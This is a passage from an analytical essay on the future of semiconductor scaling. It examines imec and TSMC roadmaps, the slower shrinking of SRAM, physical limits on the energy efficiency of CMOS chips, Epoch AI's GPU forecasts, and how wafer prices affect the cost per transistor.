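The dates have held up fairly well so far. TSMC originally listed A16 for 2026, and it says the process will be ready that year but that customers will start volume production in 2027. In July 2026, TSMC repeated its 2028 date for volume production of A14 and scheduled trial production for 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*). Intel's 14A and Samsung's 1.4 nm process are both expected to reach volume production later, in 2029, according to a SemiWiki forum post, *Did Intel just delay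 their 14A node by a year?*

TSMC's chairman said on the same July call that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the factories and reach large volumes, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). Any process that will make large numbers of chips in 2032 must therefore already be in development or enter it soon, so a new breakthrough could hardly affect density before then.

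### The density implied by imec's roadmap

For the years beyond 2029, imec gives gate pitch and cell height, the two lengths needed to calculate logic density. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* and Tom's Hardware give the same values for N2 and A3, and Tom's Hardware also gives values for the nodes in between. The last two columns come from multiplying the two lengths.

| Node | Date | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Product (nm²) | Density relative to N2 |
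|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 3.25 |

Density grows 3.25-fold in 13 years, which is 9.5% a year. The doubling time is

13 × ln 2 / ln 3.25 = 7.6 years.

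Doubling every two years would multiply density by 90 over the same period.

Gate pitch stays at 42 nm from A10 to A5, and its reduction over the whole roadmap raises density by a factor of only 1.23. Reducing cell height raises density by a factor of 2.64, mostly because the number of tracks falls from six to three. The number of tracks can't keep falling, since a cell needs some to connect its transistors. After A3, imec would have to find another way to raise density.

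The calculation depends somewhat on the starting point, because imec's N2 is a generic process rather than a company's product. Tom's Hardware gives a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of 160 nm for the densest version of Intel's 18A, which competes with N2. From that version of 18A to A3, density would rise 4.1-fold, doubling every 6.4 years. The generic figures fit TSMC's well, at least at first, since they imply a 22% density gain from N2 to A14 and TSMC states 23%.

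On imec's roadmap, density in 2035 would be about 2.4 times that of N2. Extending past density growth in NVIDIA's chips to 2035 gave higher factors, from just under 4 to 9. NVIDIA's B200 uses an older process than N2, so its successors can also gain density by catching up to N2.

#### Density and speed

Denser transistors are useful only if the chip can run them without overheating. TSMC's A14 uses 25% to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, so a given area of logic would produce 8% to 14% less heat even with 23% more transistors.

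The longer-range forecasts are less favourable. The IRDS engineers expected chip area to shrink by 28% per node from 2020 to 2034, but the energy per switch to fall by only 11%. If the transistors switch equally often, heat per unit area then rises by 24% with every node. The engineers calculated that holding heat per unit area constant would reduce the average clock speed to 0.8 GHz by 2034, rather than the 2.9 GHz otherwise possible. imec's simulations for A10 also suggest that shrinking transistors no longer makes them much faster. The forksheet transistors at A10 match the switching speed of A14 and N2 only if manufacturers can strain the silicon in the right way. After A14, computing speed per square millimetre may well grow more slowly than transistor density.

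### Why SRAM shrinks more slowly

The figures so far apply to logic. A SemiWiki analysis from before N2 entered production found that SRAM cells, which each use six transistors to store one bit, had "virtually stopped" shrinking in the most advanced processes. IRDS attributes the slowdown to gate pitch and transistor spacing, which have both become hard to reduce. Removing wiring tracks, the main source of gains in logic, helps much less in an SRAM cell.

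TSMC publishes a density for a typical mixed chip in which logic takes up 50% of the area, SRAM 30% and analogue circuits 20%. The density gain of such a chip is

1 / (0.5 / logic gain + 0.3 / SRAM gain + 0.2 / analogue gain).

For A14, TSMC gives density ratios of 1.23 for logic and 1.2 for the whole chip. Even if analogue circuits shrink as much as logic, which is unlikely, SRAM must become about 14% denser for the chip to reach 1.2. TSMC therefore seems to expect SRAM to shrink again, and imec does too. Its forksheet layouts make an SRAM cell 22% smaller at A10 than at A14, because much of the cell consists of gaps between transistors.

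Whether this recovery continues matters a lot by the end of the roadmap. The next table applies imec's 3.25-fold gain in logic to TSMC's mixed chip, assuming no shrinkage in analogue circuits.

| SRAM density at A3 | Whole-chip density relative to N2 | Share of the shrunken chip taken up by SRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Same as N2 | 1.5 | 46% |
| Twice N2 | 2.0 | 30% |
| 3.25 times N2, like logic | 2.2 | 21% |

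Even in the best case, density increases much less for the whole chip than for its logic. SRAM density might double by 2038 if CFETs arrive in time, since SemiWiki expected them to nearly halve the size of an SRAM cell.

Chips that store a whole AI model in SRAM, to avoid waiting for main memory, would gain the least from denser logic. imec puts SRAM density at N2 at roughly 40 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, the 16 gigabytes of Llama 3 8B would need 3,200 mm² of silicon, almost four times the area of an H100 die, not counting arithmetic units. Denser logic would barely lower the cost of such a chip. The H100's 50-megabyte shared cache would take up only about 10 mm² at N2, although the chip has more SRAM inside its processing blocks.

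Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes a possible remedy in which designers make SRAM on a separate die in an older, cheaper process and stack it with the logic. They would then use the most advanced process only for the circuits that benefit from it. This would lower the cost of SRAM but not make it denser.

### How earlier roadmaps turned out

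Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* reports the dates imec gave in 2022, which readers can compare with its latest dates.

| Milestone | imec in 2022 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm node with nanosheets | 2024 | 2025 (TSMC's N2) |
| A7 node | About 2030 | 2033 |
| CFET | About 2032 | 2036 |
| A2 node, the last on the roadmap | 2036 | About 2041 |

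Every date has moved later, and the distant ones have moved the most. According to PC Gamer, the 2025 roadmap still had A2 due in 2039, so its date has slipped by two years in a single year.

The CFET date changed most recently. In mid-2026 imec named A7, due in 2033, as the node where CFETs could first appear, and in September it still wrote "most likely from A7 onwards". In November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that CFETs would not be truly commercial until the A5 generation in 2036, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). Part of the difference may be one of definition, because a technology can be a candidate for a node without most manufacturers adopting it there. But CFETs were ten years away in 2022 and are ten years away now. (Reports of the 2023 roadmap are no help, since Tom's Hardware gives both A10 in 2028 and the much later A5 as the starting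 point.)

The later CFET date does not by itself change the density figures for A7, because imec lists improved nanosheets as an alternative for that node, and they would still bring density to 1.89 times that of N2 by 2033. A5 and A3 depend on CFETs. If CFETs failed altogether, logic density might stop growing at A7, or continue to grow only through stacking complete layers of logic.

IBM is more optimistic. In June 2026 it presented a 0.7 nm technology with stacked transistors, which it says will allow at least another decade of progress (Chen, 2026, *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*). IBM says production could begin within five years, or by about 2031. However, no manufacturer has announced a production date for CFETs.

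imec has also relaxed its dimensions. An older set of slides, Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, had a gate pitch of 36 to 40 nm for A7 and beyond on a timeline that ended in 2032. The current figure is 42 nm until A5. The cell height for A10 went from 90 nm in 2025 to 98 nm in 2026. A forecaster who checks only whether a node arrives on time would miss this, because the name stays the same when the density behind it falls.

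The IRDS record is similar. IRDS (2016) projected that pitches would stop shrinking around 2024, and the 2020 edition moved this to about 2028. But the projected final gate pitch got worse, rising from 24 nm in an early edition, as quoted in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, to 38 nm in 2020. The 2020 edition also projected that manufacturers would stack the two transistor types in 2028, eight years before imec's current date.

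These delays allow a rough correction to the A3 date. In 2022 imec expected A7 in 2030, and it now expects it in 2033, so an eight-year wait has become eleven. If the 12 years from 2026 to A3 stretch in the same proportion, A3 would arrive around 2042. Logic density would then grow 7% a year from N2, doubling about every ten years, which happens to match TSMC's plans to 2029. This estimate rests on a single delay, part of which may come from causes that won't recur. Still, none of the dates in imec's 2022 roadmap that can be checked moved earlier.

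#### Have other gains replaced smaller pitches?

The late pitches have a reasonable defence. The essay *the pace of progress 4 years later* finds several items significantly delayed and quotes the IRDS roadmap's explanation: "Pitch scaling may be slowing down due to DTCO innovations and advanced packaging." DTCO, or design-technology co-optimisation, means designing the cells and the manufacturing process together to waste less space. On this view, manufacturers postponed smaller pitches because they had found easier ways to fit more onto a chip, such as moving the power wires to the back.

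A delay in pitch does not always mean a delay in density. A16 uses the same generation of transistors as N2 but gains 7% to 10% in density from its power wiring. Huawei folded the logic of a phone processor into a stack, which raised density by 53.5% to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, according to 凤凰网.

But TSMC's stated gains already include everything it achieves by designing cells and process together, and they total only 7% a year. If the substitutes had fully made up for the slower shrinking of pitches, total density would have kept growing at its old rate. Packaging and stacking put more transistors above each square millimetre of the finished product, but the manufacturer still has to process every layer of silicon, so the cost per transistor need not fall. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) reviewed the industry's main research conference of late 2025 in *Interconnects Beyond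 Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* and judged that improvements in scaling, power consumption and chip cost had "slowed to a crawl".

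## Calculations of the physical limits of silicon chips

Physics can set an upper limit on what any chip process could achieve, regardless of time or cost. This limit rules out forecasts above it but, unlike a roadmap, gives no dates for when chips will reach it. Chips may also stop improving far below the limit if each further step becomes too expensive.

The limit on energy efficiency is the most useful one for estimating the cost of computation, because a chip's owner pays for all the electricity it draws, all of which becomes heat. Energy efficiency, in operations per joule, is a chip's speed in FLOP/s divided by its power in watts. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule at peak speed.

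### The least energy an operation can take

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far this figure could rise for CMOS chips, the standard kind built from n-type and p-type transistors. They add the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²).

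They use 4-bit numbers, because shorter numbers need less energy and they want an upper bound on efficiency.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy per switch. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A transistor working at that energy would make constant errors from random thermal motion, so Ho and colleagues assume that a reliable transistor needs at least ten times that energy.

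The estimate of the number of switches starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. This circuit needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch at any one time, so the minimum is 30 switches. Real chips also need transistors to control the calculation. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. The upper end of the range is therefore 3,000 switches.

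A chip has to recharge its wires repeatedly as signals change. The charge per centimetre of wire has barely changed since 2007, although wires have become much thinner. Lowering the voltage saves the most energy, because the energy used depends on the square of the voltage. In theory transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but they would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect the error correction needed at that voltage to cancel the energy savings, and set the minimum at 0.1 volts.

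| Input | Most favourable value | Least favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wires | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The calculations leave out the current that leaks through idle transistors. With an older transistor design, leakage in a chip of the H100's size would waste 520 watts, but with FinFETs it wastes about 0.01 watts.

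Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, giving each order of magnitude equal weight. The results have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. This spread comes from the ranges they chose, so it reflects their uncertainty about what engineers could achieve.

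Comparing the result with an H100 requires converting it to 16 bits. The simplest way to multiply two numbers pairs every bit of one with every bit of the other, so numbers four times as long take 16 times as much energy to multiply. After this conversion, the ceiling is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

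The central estimate is much more optimistic than the industry's own projections. The least favourable values for the wires are based on the 2022 IRDS roadmap, which looked ahead to 2037. With those values and 300 wires per operation (the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale), the formula gives only about 11 times the H100's efficiency. Most of the 207-fold gain therefore depends on lower voltages, shorter wires and lower capacitance than the IRDS engineers expected by 2037.

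### How much of the gain the newest chips have used

NVIDIA has since released three more generations. The table shows the calculated ceiling for each number format divided by the chip's efficiency in that format, using NVIDIA's figures for the Blackwell chips and its specifications for Rubin, the 2026 generation. The 16-bit speed of the Blackwell chips is taken as half their 8-bit speed. Rubin's power is taken as 1.8 kilowatts, which *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* (Tom's Hardware) reported before the chip's release.

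| Chip | Power | Gain left at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 207× | 410× | No 4-bit hardware |
| Blackwell (2024) | 1,200 W | 140× | 280× | 560× |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 165× | 330× | 440× |
| Rubin (2026) | about 1,800 W | 130× | 120× | 240× |

Efficiency rose 1.6-fold in four years at 16 bits (12% a year) and 3.4-fold at 8 bits (36% a year). The 8-bit rate is close to the 40% a year that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for AI hardware in general. NVIDIA has been designing its chips to favor numbers with fewer bits. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while Rubin is more than four times as fast. Rubin's gain fits the assumption that energy rises with the square of a number's length.

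When chips will reach the efficiency ceiling depends on how fast efficiency grows as well as on where the ceiling is. If efficiency keeps growing at the 8-bit rate, chips will reach the central estimate of the ceiling in about 2042, and one standard deviation either side of that estimate gives 2036 to 2047. At the 16-bit rate, they would reach it in the late 2060s. Both calculations assume steady growth up to the ceiling, which is unlikely because the last gains are usually the hardest.

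### A model that predicts when GPUs stop improving

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) combines a trend with a limit on transistor size. The model covers 32-bit speed without matrix units. In data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, two features explained 95% of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale. One was the number of cores, the small processors that work in parallel on a GPU. The other was process size, the length in a node's name:

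log10(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size in nm).

The number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years, and process size had halved every 4.8 years. Epoch AI extended both trends until they reached a limit. Process size stops shrinking between about 3 nm and 0.7 nm, which is slightly more than the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each. The lowest number of transistors per core in the data was 600,000, and the lowest among GPUs used for AI was about 2.4 million.

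Epoch AI simulated 1,000 paths, in which the median date for reaching the physical limit was 2030 for transistor size and 2033 for the number of cores. It concluded that progress in chip speed would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

Newer chips provide a test of the formula. It predicts 62 trillion FLOP/s for Blackwell Ultra, which has 20,480 cores and uses a 4 nm process. The chip's core count and clock speed of about 1.9 GHz imply roughly 78 trillion, so the prediction was only about a fifth too low. Rubin reaches 130 trillion FLOP/s (1.3 × 10^14), which is already within the predicted final range a year before the earliest end date.

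The model's end date deserves little weight because process size is only a label. On imec's roadmap, the A3 node of 2038 has a nominal size of 0.3 nm, less than half the smallest size the model allows, but its gate pitch is still 39 nm. Epoch AI knew that process size was not a real measurement but kept it because it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of transistors in the past.

The date also depends on which GPUs are used to estimate the trend. When Epoch AI used typical GPUs instead of the fastest ones, the median date for the end of progress moved from 2033 to 2039. The predicted maximum for a typical GPU was then higher than for a top one, which makes no sense if both have the same physical limits. Epoch AI attributed this to typical GPUs still catching up and trusted the earlier date more.

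Designers have not reduced the number of transistors per core. Blackwell Ultra has about 10 million per core, because much of its silicon now goes to matrix units, which Epoch AI's model leaves out. Rubin does 4-bit matrix calculations about 270 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones. A plateau in the quantity Epoch AI modelled would therefore be weak evidence about the cost of AI.

Epoch AI also converted its final speeds into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming that each GPU runs for three years. This appears to be a mistake. One GPU performs that many FLOP in three years, so the figures would be correct only if a GPU cost one dollar.

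### A ceiling on transistor density

In 2021 the technology writer Veedrac argued that transistor density could still rise 20-fold to 100-fold. The 20-fold figure is the ratio of about a billion transistors per square millimetre, which Veedrac inferred from the IRDS projection for 2028, to the roughly 50 million in GPUs of the time. According to Epoch AI's summary, the 100-fold figure depends on whether manufacturers can stack dies without losing much to wiring and power.

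Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies of about 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. That is about 210 million per square millimetre, or about four times the density from which Veedrac projected a 20-fold gain. Density has grown 21% a year since the H100, partly because NVIDIA moved to a 3 nm process. At the 9.5% a year that imec's roadmap implies for logic, it would reach a billion per square millimetre, the full 20-fold gain, in about 2043. That gain may well be physically possible, but 2028 is far too early to expect it.

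### What the energy ceiling means in money

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar buys 36 million joules of electricity. Multiplying this by a chip's efficiency in operations per joule gives the number of operations per dollar of electricity.

| | 16-bit operations per joule | Operations per dollar of electricity | Electricity for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^19 | $2 million |
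| Rubin | 2.2 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^19 | $1.3 million |
| Calculated ceiling | 2.9 × 10^14 | 10^22 | $9,400 |

These figures cover only the chips and assume that they run at peak speed. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out to 2,500 watts per chip, about 40% more than the chip itself uses.

Cheaper manufacturing can reduce the cost of computation only so far, because a chip's owner must also pay for electricity. Even if an H100 were free, the cost of its computation would fall only about 12-fold. Any further reduction would have to come from more efficient chips or cheaper electricity.

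Whether the floor starts to matter in the 2030s depends on two growth rates. The ratio of electricity cost to chip cost changes each year by a factor of

(1 + growth in speed per dollar) / (1 + growth in operations per joule).

If speed per dollar grows 49% a year and energy efficiency 40%, electricity's share of the combined chip and power cost rises from 9% to 15% in ten years. If efficiency grows only 20% a year, the share reaches 45%. In Epoch AI's price data, the GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Its performance per joule, also measured as operations multiplied by bits, is only 1.9 times as high. For the same computation, the cost of electricity relative to the chip has therefore already risen by about a fifth.

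#### The hardware ceiling in an economic model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses the energy ceiling to limit how much computation a dollar of hardware can provide. It multiplies about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule by the 3.6 × 10^8 joules that a dollar would buy if electricity fell to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. It rounds the result to 10^24 FLOP per dollar and spreads it over ten years of use, for a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware. The starting value, based on the H100, is 10^18, so hardware could improve 100,000-fold.

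Two choices make this ceiling very high. The efficiency figure is for 4-bit numbers, but the starting value is the H100's 16-bit speed. Using 16 bits for both lowers the ceiling to about 10^22. Keeping the electricity price at 10 cents lowers it further to about 10^21, the bottom of the range *GATE* lets users choose from. The calculation also leaves out the price of the chips, and the developers concede that other bottlenecks may come first.

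In the model, hardware progress slows as it approaches the ceiling. The growth rate is multiplied by

(log ceiling − log current value) / (log ceiling − log starting value).

At the model's initial growth rate of 27.5% a year, a tenfold improvement would take about nine years. After that improvement, growth is 80% of its unrestricted rate with the published ceiling and 67% with a ceiling of 10^21. Even a hundredfold error in the ceiling therefore changes the model's hardware costs only modestly before the mid-2030s.

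### Designs that could escape the limits

Stacking layers of transistors would get around limits on density, but the 2022 GPU model leaves it out. Stacking is mature for memory, where HBM already uses it, but much less developed for logic. Even CFETs, which have only two layers, are about ten years from commercial use. The main obstacle is heat. An H100 already produces up to 0.9 watts per square millimetre of die, and ten such layers running at full speed would produce ten times as much from the same area. Stacking can save some energy by shortening wires, but it does not remove the energy ceiling.

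Ho and colleagues limit their estimate to digital chips that represent information as electric charge and keep memory separate from processing. The estimate therefore excludes analogue chips, chips that calculate inside their memory, and chips that send signals as light. Optical links already carry data between machines in data centres, but leading AI chips still do their arithmetic with ordinary digital transistors.

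Reversible computing would break the most important assumption, that a chip loses the energy of every switch as heat. A reversible circuit moves charge gradually and recovers much of the energy for the next operation. Ho and colleagues consider this very hard to build in CMOS because engineers would have to redesign circuits to keep signals in step. So far it exists only in small experimental circuits. Moving charge gradually also makes a chip slower. Running an H100 at half speed would double the hardware cost per operation to save on electricity, which makes up less than a tenth of the combined cost of hardware and electricity. Reversible chips would make economic sense only if hardware became so cheap that electricity was the main expense.

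## Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

Physics would allow far denser chips than today's, but density makes computation cheaper only if each additional transistor costs less than before. Chip designers such as NVIDIA and Apple buy wafers from a contract manufacturer, or foundry, usually TSMC. What they pay for a transistor is therefore

cost per transistor = wafer price / (usable area × density × yield).

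The usable area is somewhat less than the wafer's full 70,700 mm².

The buyer usually bears the risk of a poor yield. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*, TSMC sells whole wafers, including any faulty dies, but may compensate a customer if the yield falls 10% to 15% short of its target. Apple is rumoured to be the only customer that pays per chip.

### Why each new process costs more per wafer

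In *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), then Intel's head of manufacturing, attributed the rising cost per unit area to more complex processing, more advanced machines and more steps. Much of the increase comes from lithography, the printing of the pattern. Below about 28 nm, the finest lines are too close together for ordinary ultraviolet light to print in one exposure. Factories therefore printed every other line, then printed the lines in between with a second exposure. Each additional exposure needs its own coating, etching and inspection. In *Paradigm Shift in Semiconductor Industry*, Or-Bach (2014) reproduces a chart from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries showing the cost of this double patterning.

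Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength, so it can again print such lines in one exposure. But an EUV machine from ASML, the only supplier, costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. The newest version, High-NA, costs $300 million to $400 million, as *Google Data Indicates Transistor Costs Are Expected to Increase* reports.

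The price of an EUV machine is spread over many wafers. Suppose a $200 million machine makes 150 exposures an hour, runs 80% of the time and lasts five years. It then makes 5.3 million exposures at $38 each, so a process with 20 EUV layers needs about $760 of machine time per wafer. On the same assumptions, a $400 million machine would cost $76 per exposure, which saves money where one exposure replaces two ordinary EUV exposures and the steps between them.

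The whole factory adds more to the cost of a wafer. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a leading-edge factory at $20 billion to $30 billion. If the factory processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, the investment comes to between $6,700 and $10,000 per wafer, roughly a third to a half of the reported price of an N3 wafer. At half that volume, this investment per wafer would double.

### The case that transistors stopped getting cheaper in 2014

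Zvi Or-Bach argued in *28 nm* (2014) that 28 nm was the last process at which shrinking a transistor also made it cheaper. He had an interest in this conclusion because he runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking circuits as the alternative to shrinking them.

His argument had two parts. Wafer prices were rising fast enough to cancel most of the gain in logic density, according to calculations by Handel Jones of the consulting firm IBS. Most of a chip also consists of circuits that shrink less than logic. Or-Bach cited figures under which two further process generations would make logic about four times denser but SRAM only 1.1 times. SRAM took up more than 65% of an average mixed chip, and input-output and analogue circuits more than 10%. If those last circuits don't shrink at all, the whole chip becomes denser by a factor of only

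1 / (0.65 / 1.1 + 0.25 / 4 + 0.10 / 1) = 1.33.

A wafer price increase of more than a third would then make the same chip more expensive on the newer process.

Intel disagreed. Holt accepted that cost per area was rising faster than before, but reported that Intel had offset this with larger density gains than usual, keeping its cost per transistor on its historical downward trend. Or-Bach (2015), in *Intel -- The Litmus Test*, asked whom to believe, since an Intel chart showed the decline accelerating at 14 and 10 nm. Intel had an interest too, and it was describing its own factories, while Or-Bach drew largely on data about companies that buy wafers from others. Sekar (2016), in *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, later presented an IBS cost table as confirmation of Or-Bach's claim, but this is weak support because the original analysis already relied on IBS and both pieces appeared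 on MonolithIC 3D's blog.

Milind Shah gave more independent confirmation in December 2023. TechSpot's *Google IT hardware manager says Moore's Law has been dead* identifies him as Google's head of chip packaging. Each new process used to cut the cost of a transistor to about 0.7 times its previous level. In a course at the industry's main research conference, Shah said this decline had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat", as Or-Bach reports. Tom's Hardware describes his chart as showing a flat or even rising cost since 28 nm. Eben Upton, the head of Raspberry Pi, told Tom's Hardware in 2019 that 28 nm had the lowest cost per transistor.

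Dan Hutcheson, a chip analyst who had championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, writes in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) that the cost of a wafer per unit area now rises faster than density, because processing has become so complex. This could be true even if Or-Bach was wrong that transistor costs have been flat since 28 nm.

### What reported wafer prices imply

TSMC does not publish its prices. The analyst Ben Bajarin, whose figures come from a third-party supply-chain report, estimates that Apple paid $5,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2013 and $18,000 for a 3 nm wafer in 2024. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* collects press estimates of $2,000 for a 90 nm wafer in 2004, $3,000 for 28 nm in 2014, $10,000 for 7 nm in 2018 and $16,000 for 5 nm in 2020. By the press estimates, the price rose by half from 2004 to 2014 and more than fivefold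 from 2014 to 2020.

The table combines such prices with headline densities, which apply to tightly packed logic. The densities for 28 nm and N3 come from a reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article. The N2 figure includes the 1.15-fold gain that TSMC presented in December 2024, according to Lammers, and the A16 figure includes the 7% to 10% gain TSMC states for that process. The last column assumes that dies cover the whole wafer and that they all work. Prices here and below are not adjusted for inflation.

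| Process | Wafer price | Where the price comes from | Headline density (millions per mm²) | Cost of a billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000–5,000 | Press estimate (low), analyst's estimate (high) | 14 | $3.03–5.05 |
| N3 | $18,000–20,000 | Analyst's estimate (low), press report (high) | 300 | $0.85–0.94 |
| N2 | $20,000–30,000 | Press reports | 345 | $0.82–1.23 |
| A16 | Up to $45,000 | Press report from before production | about 375 | Up to $1.70 |

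On these numbers, a transistor at N3 costs between 17% and 31% of what it did at 28 nm. The cost fell more slowly than under the old trend of a 30% cut at each step, which would have brought it to 12% after the six steps from 28 nm to 3 nm.

### Why Shah's line is flat

Headline densities overstate what real chips achieve. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, which calibrated an older industry roadmap with foundry data, found that density had grown by less than a factor of two per process since 2008, and called the shortfall a "scaling gap". The next table therefore uses NVIDIA chips. The GK104 is a 2012 graphics processor with 3.5 billion transistors on 294 mm². The wafer price range for the H100 includes later reports of $18,000 to $20,000 for its 4 nm process, a version of 5 nm.

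| Chip | Process | Achieved density (millions per mm²) | Wafer price | Cost of a billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GK104 (2012) | 28 nm | 12 | $3,000–5,000 | $3.57–5.94 |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 98 | $16,000–20,000 | $2.31–2.89 |
| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 210 | $18,000–20,000 | $1.21–1.35 |

The H100 was NVIDIA's main AI chip when Shah spoke. With the lower price for 28 nm wafers, its transistors cost only 19% to 35% less than those of the GK104, released ten years earlier. Differences in yield could reduce or eliminate this saving. If 90% of the small GK104 dies worked but only 70% of the much larger H100 dies did, the H100's cost per transistor would be between 17% lower and 4% higher. Shah's line is a fair description of very large chips up to 2023 if the comparison starts from the cheapest 28 nm wafers.

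Or-Bach's forecast fits other chips poorly. Bajarin's data cover Apple's phone processors, which mix logic, SRAM and input-output circuits in the way Or-Bach described. These processors went from 1 billion transistors at 28 nm to 20 billion at 3 nm, while the die stayed between 80 and 125 mm². At Bajarin's prices of 7 and 25 cents per square millimetre, the cost of a billion transistors fell from about $7 to $1.25, assuming a 100 mm² die in both cases. Even with an 80 mm² die at 28 nm and a 125 mm² die at 3 nm, the cost fell by a factor of 3.6. The forecast failed here partly because SRAM shrank more than Or-Bach had expected. By his later account, it did not stop shrinking until 5 nm.

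PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* raises a similar objection. NVIDIA's AD104, a 5 nm-class successor to the 28 nm GK104, is about the same size but has ten times as many transistors, and the article doubts that NVIDIA pays ten times as much for it. Wafer prices support that doubt, since a 5 nm-class wafer at $16,000 costs only 3.2 to 5.3 times as much as a 28 nm wafer. The article also uses retail prices, but these are weak evidence because the silicon in a GK104 cost only $12 to $21 before yield losses. Even a tenfold increase could have gone unnoticed in the price of a graphics card that sells for several hundred dollars.

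The difference between price and production cost doesn't explain the flat line either. TSMC's pricing power has grown since 2012, when its technology was behind Intel's. If its profit per wafer grew faster than its costs, the production cost of a transistor fell by more than the price did, which makes the disagreement with Shah larger.

Rubin weakens the 28 nm claim further, because by this method its transistors cost about half as much as the H100's. Bajarin found much smaller density gains in Apple's recent chips, so some of Rubin's gain probably comes from NVIDIA's design rather than the process. The cost of a transistor seems to have kept falling after 28 nm, but more slowly. Apple's fell about 14% a year from 2013 to 2024, compared with the 21% to 30% a year that Flamm calculates for the period when wafer cost per area was flat.

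### From N3 to N2

A forecast for the 2030s depends on whether the newest processes still lower the cost of a transistor, and comparisons over many years can hide a recent change. For N2, the answer depends on which reported wafer price is right. HWCooling, citing the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, gives about $30,000. *Rapidus to match TSMC on 2-nanometer chip pricing, Japan firm's president says*, a Japan Times report from July 2026 carried by Design & Reuse, gives 3 million to 3.5 million yen, or roughly $20,000. The table shows the change in cost per transistor, assuming TSMC's density gain of 1.15 times and equal yields.

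| | N3 wafer at $18,000 | N3 wafer at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| N2 wafer at $20,000 | −3% | −13% |
| N2 wafer at $30,000 | +45% | +30% |

The two processes break even at an N2 price of $20,700 to $23,000, so Hutcheson's claim holds only at the higher price. The lower price is more recent and dates from after N2 entered production, which counts in its favour. But customers negotiate individually, so both prices could be right for different buyers.

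A16 looks worse on cost per transistor. If its wafers cost 50% more than N2 wafers, as China Times reported, and its density is 7% to 10% higher, each transistor costs 36% to 40% more. TSMC could still sell such wafers, because buyers also pay for speed and lower power consumption.

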